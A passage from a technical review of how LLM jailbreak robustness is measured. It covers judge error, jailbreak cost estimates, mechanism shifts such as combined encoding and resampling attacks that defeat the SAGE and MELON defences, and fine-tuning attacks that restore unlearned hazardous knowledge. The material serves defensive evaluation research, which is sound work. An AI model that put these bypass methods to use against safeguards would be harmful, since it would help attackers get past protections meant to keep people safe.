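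The judge's errors are a bigger problem. If it missed 23.6% of successes evenly and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures, a jailbreak would have to work on 98% of requests for the measured rate to reach 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes in the validation sample, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would be expected to score only 67%. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of random finds in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of security than it looks. In the cyber domain, the judge missed only 11.4% of successes, so a lack of finds there is stronger evidence.

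Timm and colleagues also compared the average success rates of random and expert jailbreaks across ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and domain. The two rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, meaning that the combinations most vulnerable to random jailbreaks were generally also the most vulnerable to the expert's. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not uncover new ones.

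This is the study's best evidence for extrapolating from weak attacks to stronger ones, but it covers only ten combinations. Even if they are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.7 to 0.98. The two groups also used the same techniques and gave about equal space to each of 23 basic strategies, which makes similar rankings more likely. An expert with different techniques might have found different weaknesses, as might adaptive attacks, which the leaderboard excludes.

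A ranking also doesn't predict the success rate itself. The share of jailbreaks that were universal rose 12-fold from the random result to the expert's for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini, but the odds rose by nearly the same factor, 50 for Grok and 47 for Gemini. Someone who had measured this factor on Grok could have predicted the expert's result on Gemini quite accurately from the random one. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and Gemini's random result is based on only 18 jailbreaks.

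For the two models with no finds, such a factor gives only a loose upper limit. The random test allows a share of up to 0.3%, as explained earlier, and multiplying the corresponding odds by 50 would allow an expert share of up to 13%. The expert's 500 failed attempts give a much lower limit of 0.6%.

### What the cost estimates mean

FAR.AI also converts its results into dollars. The simplest estimate divides the money spent on random jailbreaks by the number of universal ones found, which gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone.

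Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find just one universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per find × redundancy factor.

The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests any candidate that passes on 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. If 5% of candidates pass the first test, the attacker needs about 13 attempts per candidate on average, instead of the 103 needed without that test.

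The redundancy factor raises the estimate when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. But an attacker who picks candidates at random is just as likely to find one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones, so this factor probably makes the estimate too high for the attacker they describe.

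The table gives their estimates for an attacker who screens candidates and one who does not.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
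| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain at $24 by the simple average, but by this formula it is the most expensive of the four domains where the random search found anything. The ranking of domains can therefore depend on how the tester defines cost.

When the search finds no universal jailbreak, the number of finds in the formula is zero and the cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues then replace the zero with 3, the same figure as in the 95% zero-failure limit. With 1,000 candidates, an attacker would then have to try at least 334 on average for each find. Timm and colleagues report a lower limit of about $14,200 on the cost.

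The limit applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If universal jailbreaks were as common as the limit allows, a tenth of attackers would find one among their first 35 candidates, for about $1,500.

The cost figure is $14,200 for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, with or without screening. By the formula, trying every candidate on 103 requests instead of 8 should cost about 13 times as much, so $14,200 looks like a common cap rather than a separate estimate for each model. It cannot be used to rank the two robust models.

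FAR.AI's statement that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold also needs qualifying, because it compares the $58 average from one formula with a limit from the other. With screened estimates for both, the gap is 69- to 139-fold for Grok in the four domains with finds, and 24- to 46-fold for Gemini. Without screening, the limit is only 2.3 times the cost of breaking Gemini's cyber safeguards. Timm and colleagues found the same order of models when they varied the formula's settings, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

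Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for later models. In reports from November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models' ranking could change if the attacker made a hundred attempts.

### Hours of expert work

Testers can also measure how long an expert takes to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. Its red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for the earlier system in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. For the later system they had to develop a new one, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

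The 40-fold difference comes from a single jailbreak time for each system. If an attacker has a constant chance per hour of finding a jailbreak, single times vary so much that the true ratio of the average times could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. How each system was broken is stronger evidence that the second was harder to break, because a known weakness was enough for the first but not for the second.

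The time experts need to break a model's safeguards also varies within a single company's products. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found models with openly released weights 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Researchers who measure attack effort in hours therefore have to specify the kind of request and the attacker's access as well as the model.

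Suppose an expert needs 7 hours on average to succeed, again at a constant hazard rate. A one-hour test would succeed only 13% of the time, and testers would need about 21 hours to have a 95% chance of success. In this simple model, which Littlewood and colleagues considered naive, only the total number of hours matters.

The model is especially doubtful when the attacker has to invent something. An expert may have almost no chance of success in the first few hours, while learning how the safeguards respond. In that case the hazard rate rises with time, and a hundred experts working separately for one hour each could all fail where one would succeed in a day. Neither the institute's two times nor the average numbers of attempts in Zaremba and colleagues' experiment is enough to tell which description is right. To find out, testers would have to record when each success came and how long each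 unsuccessful tester worked before stopping.

The same information would help in judging Anthropic's report that thousands of hours of red teaming on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak. If the hazard rate rises with time, those hours are much stronger evidence of robustness when individual testers worked for weeks than when thousands of people each tried for an hour.

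## When a stronger attacker succeeds by a different route

A curve of attack success describes only the weaknesses that the tested attack used. A mechanism shift occurs when a stronger attack on a language model succeeds through a weakness that the weaker attack never used. The stronger attack's results then do not follow the weaker attack's curve, however well that curve fits the weaker attack's data.

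Suppose a model has two weaknesses. On a given request, each attempt has an independent chance p₁ of succeeding through the first and p₂ of succeeding through the second. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)^N × (1 − p₂)^N.

For a weak attack that uses only the first weakness, p₂ is zero. If p₁ is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 9.5%. More testing with this attack would make that figure more precise but would give no information about the second weakness. If a stronger attack also uses the second weakness and p₂ is 5%, the chance rises to 99.5%.

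Either weakness is enough for an attack to succeed here, just as any one of several competing failure mechanisms can make a product fail. Layered safeguards are different because an attack has to get past all of them. One attack might pass a filter 90% of the time but get the model behind it to comply only 1% of the time, while another might pass the filter 1% of the time and get the model to comply 90% of the time. If the two steps are independent, each attack succeeds on 0.9% of attempts, but an attack that combined their strengths would succeed on 81%.

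A higher success rate alone does not mean the mechanism has changed. FAR.AI's expert jailbreaks succeeded far more often than its random ones but apparently exploited the same weaknesses.

### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Researchers saw mechanism shifts in image classifiers before they studied language models. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual method calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then alters the image step by step to increase that error.

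*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked by hiding the gradient. They used operations with no useful gradient, added randomness, or used such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. Giving the usual attack more steps would have helped little, because it had no reliable direction to follow.

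The classifiers still made the same kinds of mistakes. Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the missing gradients and averaging over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Used alone, each of the six classified at most 9% of the attacked images correctly. One of the two defences that did not hide the gradient trained the classifier on attacked images. It still classified 47% correctly, and the new attacks did not disprove its designers' claims.

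Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a hidden gradient:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack with query-only access does better than one with full access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

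The third and clearest sign that an attack is not working properly is that it fails even when it can change every pixel without limit. An attacker with that freedom can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a defence whose designers reported that attacks succeeded at most 30% of the time, even with changes twice as large as the whole range of pixel values. That figure should have made them doubt the attack. A better attack succeeded 92% of the time with changes of a quarter of the range.

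*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned such signs into a longer list of checks. It includes confirming that doubling the number of attack steps no longer raises the success rate, and trying the attack on a model that the testers have deliberately broken. But the paper calls the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warns against following it mechanically.

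Other researchers treated the five signs as a complete test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that a defence that added random noise inside the network showed none of the five signs but still depended on a hidden gradient. In one experiment, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, which was lower than without the noise.

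### Defences that stopped only the attacks they were tested on

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed more than 50 image defences. It predicts that the pattern is unlikely to repeat for language models because attacks on them take so much computing power, rather than because their defences are better. Few outsiders would have the means or the motive to retest a published defence.

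Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of these defences. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the prediction about outsiders may still be right. The defences came in four types: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters, and checks that rely on the attacker not knowing about them. The team tested two of the defences against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injections, in the usual sense of hidden instructions.

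The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the adaptive attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and their success rates exceeded 90% for most of them. Against the two jailbreak defences they reached 98% and 100%. They checked the successes by hand, because automated attacks sometimes exploit the scoring instead of the model.

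For the prompt injections, they also report a static attack's success rate on 32 combinations of model and defence, including four models with no added defence. The next table groups their results by that rate.

| ASR of static attack | Number of combinations | Lowest and highest ASR of adaptive search | Average ASR of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 47% to 89% | 69% |
| 1% to 6% | 7 | 61% to 99% | 89% |
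| 15% to 35% | 13 | 82% to 100% | 95% |

Combinations that fully resisted the static attack also tended to resist the search better. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 8 of the 12 combinations in the first row involve the same model, GPT-5 Mini. The static results are useless for predicting how high the adaptive success rate will be, since combinations with a measured static rate of zero had adaptive rates from 47% to 89%.

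Part of the increase may come from the number of attempts alone, because the static attack used one fixed text while the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Every strategy that Nasr and colleagues noticed in the search was already in the literature or on the internet. The attacks that beat the extra-instruction defences were also of the same types that beat the undefended models, so those defences had blocked particular examples of a weakness without fixing the weakness itself.

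Two other defences are better examples of a mechanism shift. The first, a hidden check called MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task and compares the two runs. A search designed without knowledge of this check succeeded 76% of the time against one model. When the attacker knew the design, the search found a way to exploit the difference between the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%. A generic attack isn't designed to look for such a weakness, because it exists only in the defended system.

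An attacking model that learned by trial and error made almost no progress at first against Data Sentinel, another hidden check. Midway through training it found a few inputs that partly worked, and its score then jumped. Its score rose smoothly against other defences. Someone who fitted a curve to the early rounds against Data Sentinel would have predicted that the attack would keep failing.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but the human successes show that this plateau was a limit of that search rather than of attackers in general.

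This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them tried while the search ran once per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent searches to do better than one.

The share of human submissions that succeeded would have predicted the final result poorly. In one challenge, submissions against five of six models succeeded more often with a filter than without it. The people who attempted the two versions probably differed in skill or effort, since the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

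Human testers don't always find more than automated attacks do. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an automated adaptive search had found a universal jailbreak for a safeguard against which human testers had managed only one full success in about 3,700 hours. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, random resampling failed even against basic filters.

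### Two weak attacks combined

Combining attacks that testers already know can also create a new route. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a defence that tells a model to assess each request before answering. Its designers had reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average. The study combined best-of-N sampling, which used random changes to the characters, with an encoding, which expresses the request in a different form. Testers normally try an encoding only once, but the combined attack submitted the encoded request 100 times.

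| Model | Encoding, 1 attempt | Random changes, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts | Encoding, 100 attempts, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

The stricter standard counts only answers with details someone could use. By that standard, Llama's result is still serious, but Gemma's single success is consistent with a true rate of zero.

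Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the combined attack did 9 to 68 times better than the sum of its two parts, but that ratio makes the result look more surprising than it is. If every request had the same chance of success, the single-attempt rates for the encoding would imply success rates of 99%, 83% and 20% after 100 attempts. The measured rates are lower, as expected when some requests are harder than others. A tester could have forecast a large increase by trying the encoding several times on each request, but not by trying only random changes, because their success rate stayed near zero.

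Testing the models without SAGE would not have given a warning either. On the undefended Llama model, the encoding succeeded on 95% of requests after 100 attempts and random changes succeeded on 89%, so the two attacks looked about equally strong.

Zhang and colleagues varied the encoding and the wording separately on the Llama model to find out which part of the attack mattered. They did this for SAGE and a filter called LlamaGuard-3. Each figure in the table is the number of requests, out of 100, for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded.

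| Request | Wording | No defence | SAGE | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same each time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain | Paraphrased each time | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Encoded | Same each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Encoded | Paraphrased each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE failed because of the encoding. Encoding the request without changing its wording raised the number of successes from 7 to 67. Paraphrasing the encoded request raised it only to 74, an increase that could be due to chance. The filter failed because the wording varied. Paraphrasing the encoded request raised successes from 13 to 57, while encoding requests that already varied raised them only from 52 to 57, which could also be due to chance.

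An attacker who repeats one text tests the filter only once, but varying the text helps only if it changes something the filter relies on. Random character changes also produced 100 different texts per request, but succeeded on only 16 requests.

Repetition helped against SAGE for another reason. The model assesses the request and answers it in a single response, so each attempt produces a new safety decision as well as a new answer. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the model's randomness, the encoded attack's successes against SAGE fell from 59 to 16 on Llama, from 17 to 1 on Qwen and from 12 to 0 on Gemma. Without a defence they fell much less, from 96 to 83 on Llama. Successes also fell less, from 21 to 13, against a defence that consults a separate model whose decision involves no randomness. Switching off randomness may also change how readily a model complies, and the undefended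 results only partly correct for this.

The filter stops most fixed encoded requests and SAGE stops most random character changes, so the obvious response is to use both. Zhang and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The attack in the last row of the table beats each defence separately, and the results do not show how often it would beat both on the same attempt. The researchers tested only open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to the leading closed models.

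### Safeguards that change during the attack

Companies also change their models and filters while people are attacking them, so a success rate measured one month may not apply the next. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that companies often do not announce these changes, which makes results nearly impossible to compare over time.

Patches can make a curve level off even when no request is impossible. Suppose an attacker makes 700 attempts a week on one request, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. If nothing changes, the attacker will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the developer's patches halve that chance every week, the expected number of successes is 0.7 in the first week, 0.35 in the second and 1.4 in total, so the chance of ever succeeding is only about 75%.

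Developers can patch quickly when they see an attack. *Rapid Response* (2024) reports that retraining a filter on a few observed jailbreaks made both those jailbreaks and new ones substantially less successful. An attacker's early attempts can therefore make later ones less likely to work, an effect that the formula for independent attempts omits.

Without retraining, a filter gets worse as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on later ones. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. In a stricter test that allowed fewer false alarms, retraining the filter every week on its own labels reduced the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This works only while jailbreaks change gradually, because a filter can't learn from a completely new kind of attack that it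 labels as harmless. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the filter.

Account bans limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the company bans an account after 100 attempts, one account gives the attacker a 9.5% chance. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs about 30 accounts. The number of attempts then depends on how many accounts the attacker can open before the company links them, and ASR@N at large N no longer describes what one user can do.

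UK AISI's search took hundreds of thousands of queries and ran on accounts exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. The search also took months to develop, and both companies whose safeguards it broke have since added protections against it. Its success rate therefore shows only what was possible against the earlier safeguards with bans switched off.

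Newer models usually resist known attacks better than older ones do. *JailMeter* (2026) reports tests of 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and success rates were generally lower on the newer models. This shows progress against known attacks, which developers can include in training, but it is weaker evidence about unpublished attacks.

*JailMeter* notes that small models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks only because they can't follow the instructions. A tester who sees such an attack fail on a small model should therefore not expect it to fail on a more capable one.

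Attackers may also wait for better models. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, gives a simple model of this choice. An attacker who has found a jailbreak can use it now or keep it for a later model that can do more harm. Using it makes it easier for the developer to discover, but waiting carries a risk that the developer will fix the weakness anyway. If the jailbreak has a half-life of h months and models' abilities double every τ months, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

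2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

compared with a value of 1 for using it immediately. The best time to wait is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if this is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from measurements of how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer tasks. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should then wait about 13 months, which nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is below three months, the attacker should use it at once.

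The essay gives no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, and its assumption about how harm grows with ability is a guess. But if some attackers are holding jailbreaks back, the attacks developers see in use are weaker than those they will eventually face. A curve fitted to the observed attacks would then underestimate the risk, even if it fit them perfectly.

### Checking attacks for a mechanism shift

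Engineers look for a mechanism shift by taking failed units apart. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is reading the successful attacks and working out which safeguard failed and why. If the stronger attack succeeds through a weakness that the weaker attack never exploited, the tester should not put both attacks' results on one curve. This check can't be done if the weaker attack never succeeded. It can also be hard to tell why an attack worked, and testers may disagree about whether two successes used the same weakness.

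Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks on each example as well as on average. If the supposedly stronger attack fails on requests where the weaker one succeeded, the two probably work in different ways, or the stronger one has a fault. The comparison would miss a new route if the stronger attack succeeded on all the same requests and used the new route on others. Each attack also needs several attempts per request, or chance differences could look like a change of mechanism.

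Raising the budget in stages can reveal a sudden change like the one against Data Sentinel, but only if the change falls within the tested range. If more queries no longer help, that shows only that the search has converged. Nasr and colleagues' searches had usually reached that point, yet human attackers still succeeded where the searches had failed.

Removing all limits works less well for language models than for images. Rando and colleagues note that testers of language models rarely set a meaningful limit on the input, so they have no natural limit to remove. A tester could provide the weights and let the attacker retrain the model, but success would be weak evidence about attacks that use only text.

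Removing one layer of protection at a time is more useful because the tester can measure how often an attack passes the filter and how often the model complies with what gets through. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, random character changes got past a filter at least once for 93 of 100 requests and the encoding did so for 60, but the models complied far more often with the encoded requests that got through. A tester who saw only the final success rates would not know that the two attacks had different strengths, or that an attacker might gain by combining them. Separate measurements can still mislead if a change that helps an attack pass the filter also makes the model less likely to understand it.

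Testers can look for such combinations by varying each part of an attack separately, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the number of combinations grows quickly. FAR.AI's toolkit of 67 techniques has 2,211 possible pairs and 47,905 groups of three. Testing every pair would miss an attack that needs three techniques or a technique outside the toolkit.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues tested the attacks that earlier studies had used to evaluate defences. They altered each image classifier so that some small change to every test image was certain to fool it, then ran the original study's attack. If the attack missed this planted weakness, its failure against the real defence was not good evidence that the defence worked. The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already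 broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

A developer could do something similar by training a weakness into a copy of a language model and asking red-teamers to find it. If they missed it, that would be a clear warning, but finding it would show only that they can find weaknesses of that kind. A planted weakness may also be easier to find than a natural one.

Testers can also miss a route because of the judge. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through harmful answers that both models miss. Testers can guard against this by using a different kind of judge and having people read a sample of the answers marked as safe.

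Finally, testers need to know whether the system changed during the test. They can run a reference attack at the beginning and end, with enough attempts to detect a difference. A drop in its success rate would suggest a patch or a new filter, but an unchanged rate would not rule one out, because the developer may have fixed a weakness that the reference attack does not use.

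## Testing with a stronger attack than the one expected

Developers can avoid extrapolating from weak attacks to strong ones by giving the tester more power than they expect any attacker to have. For example, they can give the tester the model's weights when attackers will only be able to send text. They then treat the result as an upper limit on what weaker attackers could achieve. If that limit is low enough, they don't need to know how success grows with the attacker's budget.

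### Finding weak points and predicting lifetimes

Engineers overstress products for two different purposes. In a highly accelerated life test (HALT), they expose a prototype to harsh combinations of conditions, such as vibration and rapid temperature changes, until something breaks. They then find the cause and, if they judge that it could occur in normal use, change the design or manufacturing process.

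Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) improves a product but doesn't show how long it will last. Escobar and Meeker consider it very risky to use HALT data to predict how the product will perform in normal use, because engineers change the product in response to the results. *Bridging the Gap between Quantitative and Qualitative Accelerated Life Tests* (2015) notes that case studies support using HALT to make products reliable, but that turning its few failures into a measure of improved reliability "remains elusive". By contrast, an accelerated life test can estimate lifetime because engineers study a known failure mechanism and have a well-supported acceleration model.

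Much red teaming before release resembles HALT. If testers with access to the weights find 30 jailbreaks and the developer blocks them all, the model is probably safer. But the count of 30 applies to the model before those fixes, and nobody has measured the ASR of the fixed model.

Testing with a stronger attack gives a success rate that a weaker attack should not exceed. This is a more modest claim than a lifetime prediction, because it doesn't estimate how often the weaker attack will succeed. For physical products, the upper limit holds only if extra stress never protects the product, which is false when damp air keeps a part from drying out. This condition is easier to meet with attackers because they can leave their extra power unused, as when someone who has the model's weights types an ordinary prompt.

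### When the limit holds

Let W be the highest ASR that the weaker attacker could achieve, S the highest that an attacker with the stronger access could achieve, and T the rate that the tester measures using the stronger access. If every attack open to the weaker attacker is also open to the stronger one, then

W ≤ S.

The tester's attack is only one of those open to the stronger attacker, so

T ≤ S.

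The conclusion the developer wants, W ≤ T, does not follow. Suppose W is 40% and S is 90%. A tester who reaches 70% has set a valid upper limit on W, even without finding the best attack. But another tester with the same access might reach only 25%, and that limit would be false because it is below W.

The tester therefore has to do at least as well as the weaker attacker would. This requires trying the weaker attacker's routes as well as the routes that the extra access opens, and using that access competently. Whether testers do this is an empirical question.

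### Attacks on weights and internal activations

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that change a model with attacks that change only its input. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They used a multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores about 25%, to measure how much of the knowledge each attack brought back.

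Five of the attacks used prompts. Six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal activations, one removed its least important weights, and three fine-tuned it (trained it further). One of the fine-tuning attacks used only unrelated text. The table shows results for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods. The last column gives a separate score for the model's conversation quality before any attack.

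| Model | Test score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

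A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step is too little to teach the subject from scratch, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Tamper attack resistance withstood the attacks best, but the model it produced could hardly hold a conversation.

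Fine-tuning usually gave a valid upper limit on the success of prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried a harder comparison, using a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only team members from the institute could see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models, so the limit failed on the other five. These counts don't give a failure rate for a new model, because all 65 models came from a single original model and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs.

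Other attacks were better for forecasting than the ones that gave the safest limit. Disturbing the activations, removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text recovered less knowledge, but their success correlated with that of the prompt attacks across models. Only removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still correlated clearly with the success of the institute's attack. Che and colleagues also used regression to predict the success of the best prompt attack on each model. Adding tampering results to the available predictors slightly raised the correlation between predicted and actual success, from 0.77 to 0.83.

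Tampering results from the original test also predicted the outcome poorly when the institute measured biological ability with a different test.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two success rates.

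Fine-tuning, the stronger test, also took less computation. Che and colleagues count at least 2,560 forward passes through the model for their gradient-guided prompt searches, and 1 to 16 forward and backward passes for fine-tuning. Their detailed settings include fine-tuning runs of up to 50 steps, which still needed far less computation than the searches.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before a release

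OpenAI used this kind of test to help decide whether to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The assumed attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

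Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The upper limit on the attack success rate for an attacker with the weights is therefore close to 100%, which is valid but not very informative. They then measured what the model could do once it was willing to help.

For the biology tests, they trained the model to browse the web and gave it further practice in the subject. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version beat an expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

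The main comparison was with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 and, with browsing, 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model.

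In cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the statistical uncertainty. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either area.

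Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. They used small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also estimated, by fitting a curve to repeated attempts, that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Part of their worst case therefore depends on the kind of upward extrapolation that a worst-case test is supposed to avoid.

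Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models. This probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, which is safer than understating it. But they warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before developers release weights. *TamperBench* (2026) tests different models with the same set of tampering attacks and measures how harmful and how useful each model is afterwards.

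Thinking Machines, an AI company, released the weights of its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports tests on versions fine-tuned to suppress refusals. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, also from the company, adds that these versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models provide. Neither document gives the scores or the amount of effort put into the fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot tell how close the tests came to eliciting the most harmful help the model could give.

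Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes releasing a 32-billion-parameter coding model without testing a maliciously fine-tuned version. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That is a weak reason to leave fine-tuning out, because one expert can fine-tune the model and post the result. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Meta also observed that models sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge without attempting it, and thought safety training might be the cause. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to safety training, whose effects fine-tuning could remove. Meta says it intends to explore malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

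Even a good test limits only what attackers can do with the methods available at the time. Attackers can apply later methods to the same weights, and a developer cannot take back weights people have already downloaded.

### How a strong test can fall short

An attack that uses more access is not always stronger. On the original Llama model in Che and colleagues' study, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. That model had not been through unlearning, so fine-tuning had little to recover, but a good prompt could apparently help the model use what it knew. Anyone with the weights could have sent the same prompt, so 71% understates what an attacker with that access could achieve. Testers can avoid this underestimate by also trying prompt attacks, on both the original and the tampered model, and keeping the highest score.

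In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, by contrast, access to the weights seems to have added little. The model never refused the hacking challenges. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, and its earlier training had already worked on such general skills. None of the alternatives that Wallace and colleagues tried, including training on another model's successful solutions, added more than four percentage points. Unless they overlooked a better method, an ordinary user could already get nearly everything that an attacker with the weights could, so the upper limit is also a good estimate.

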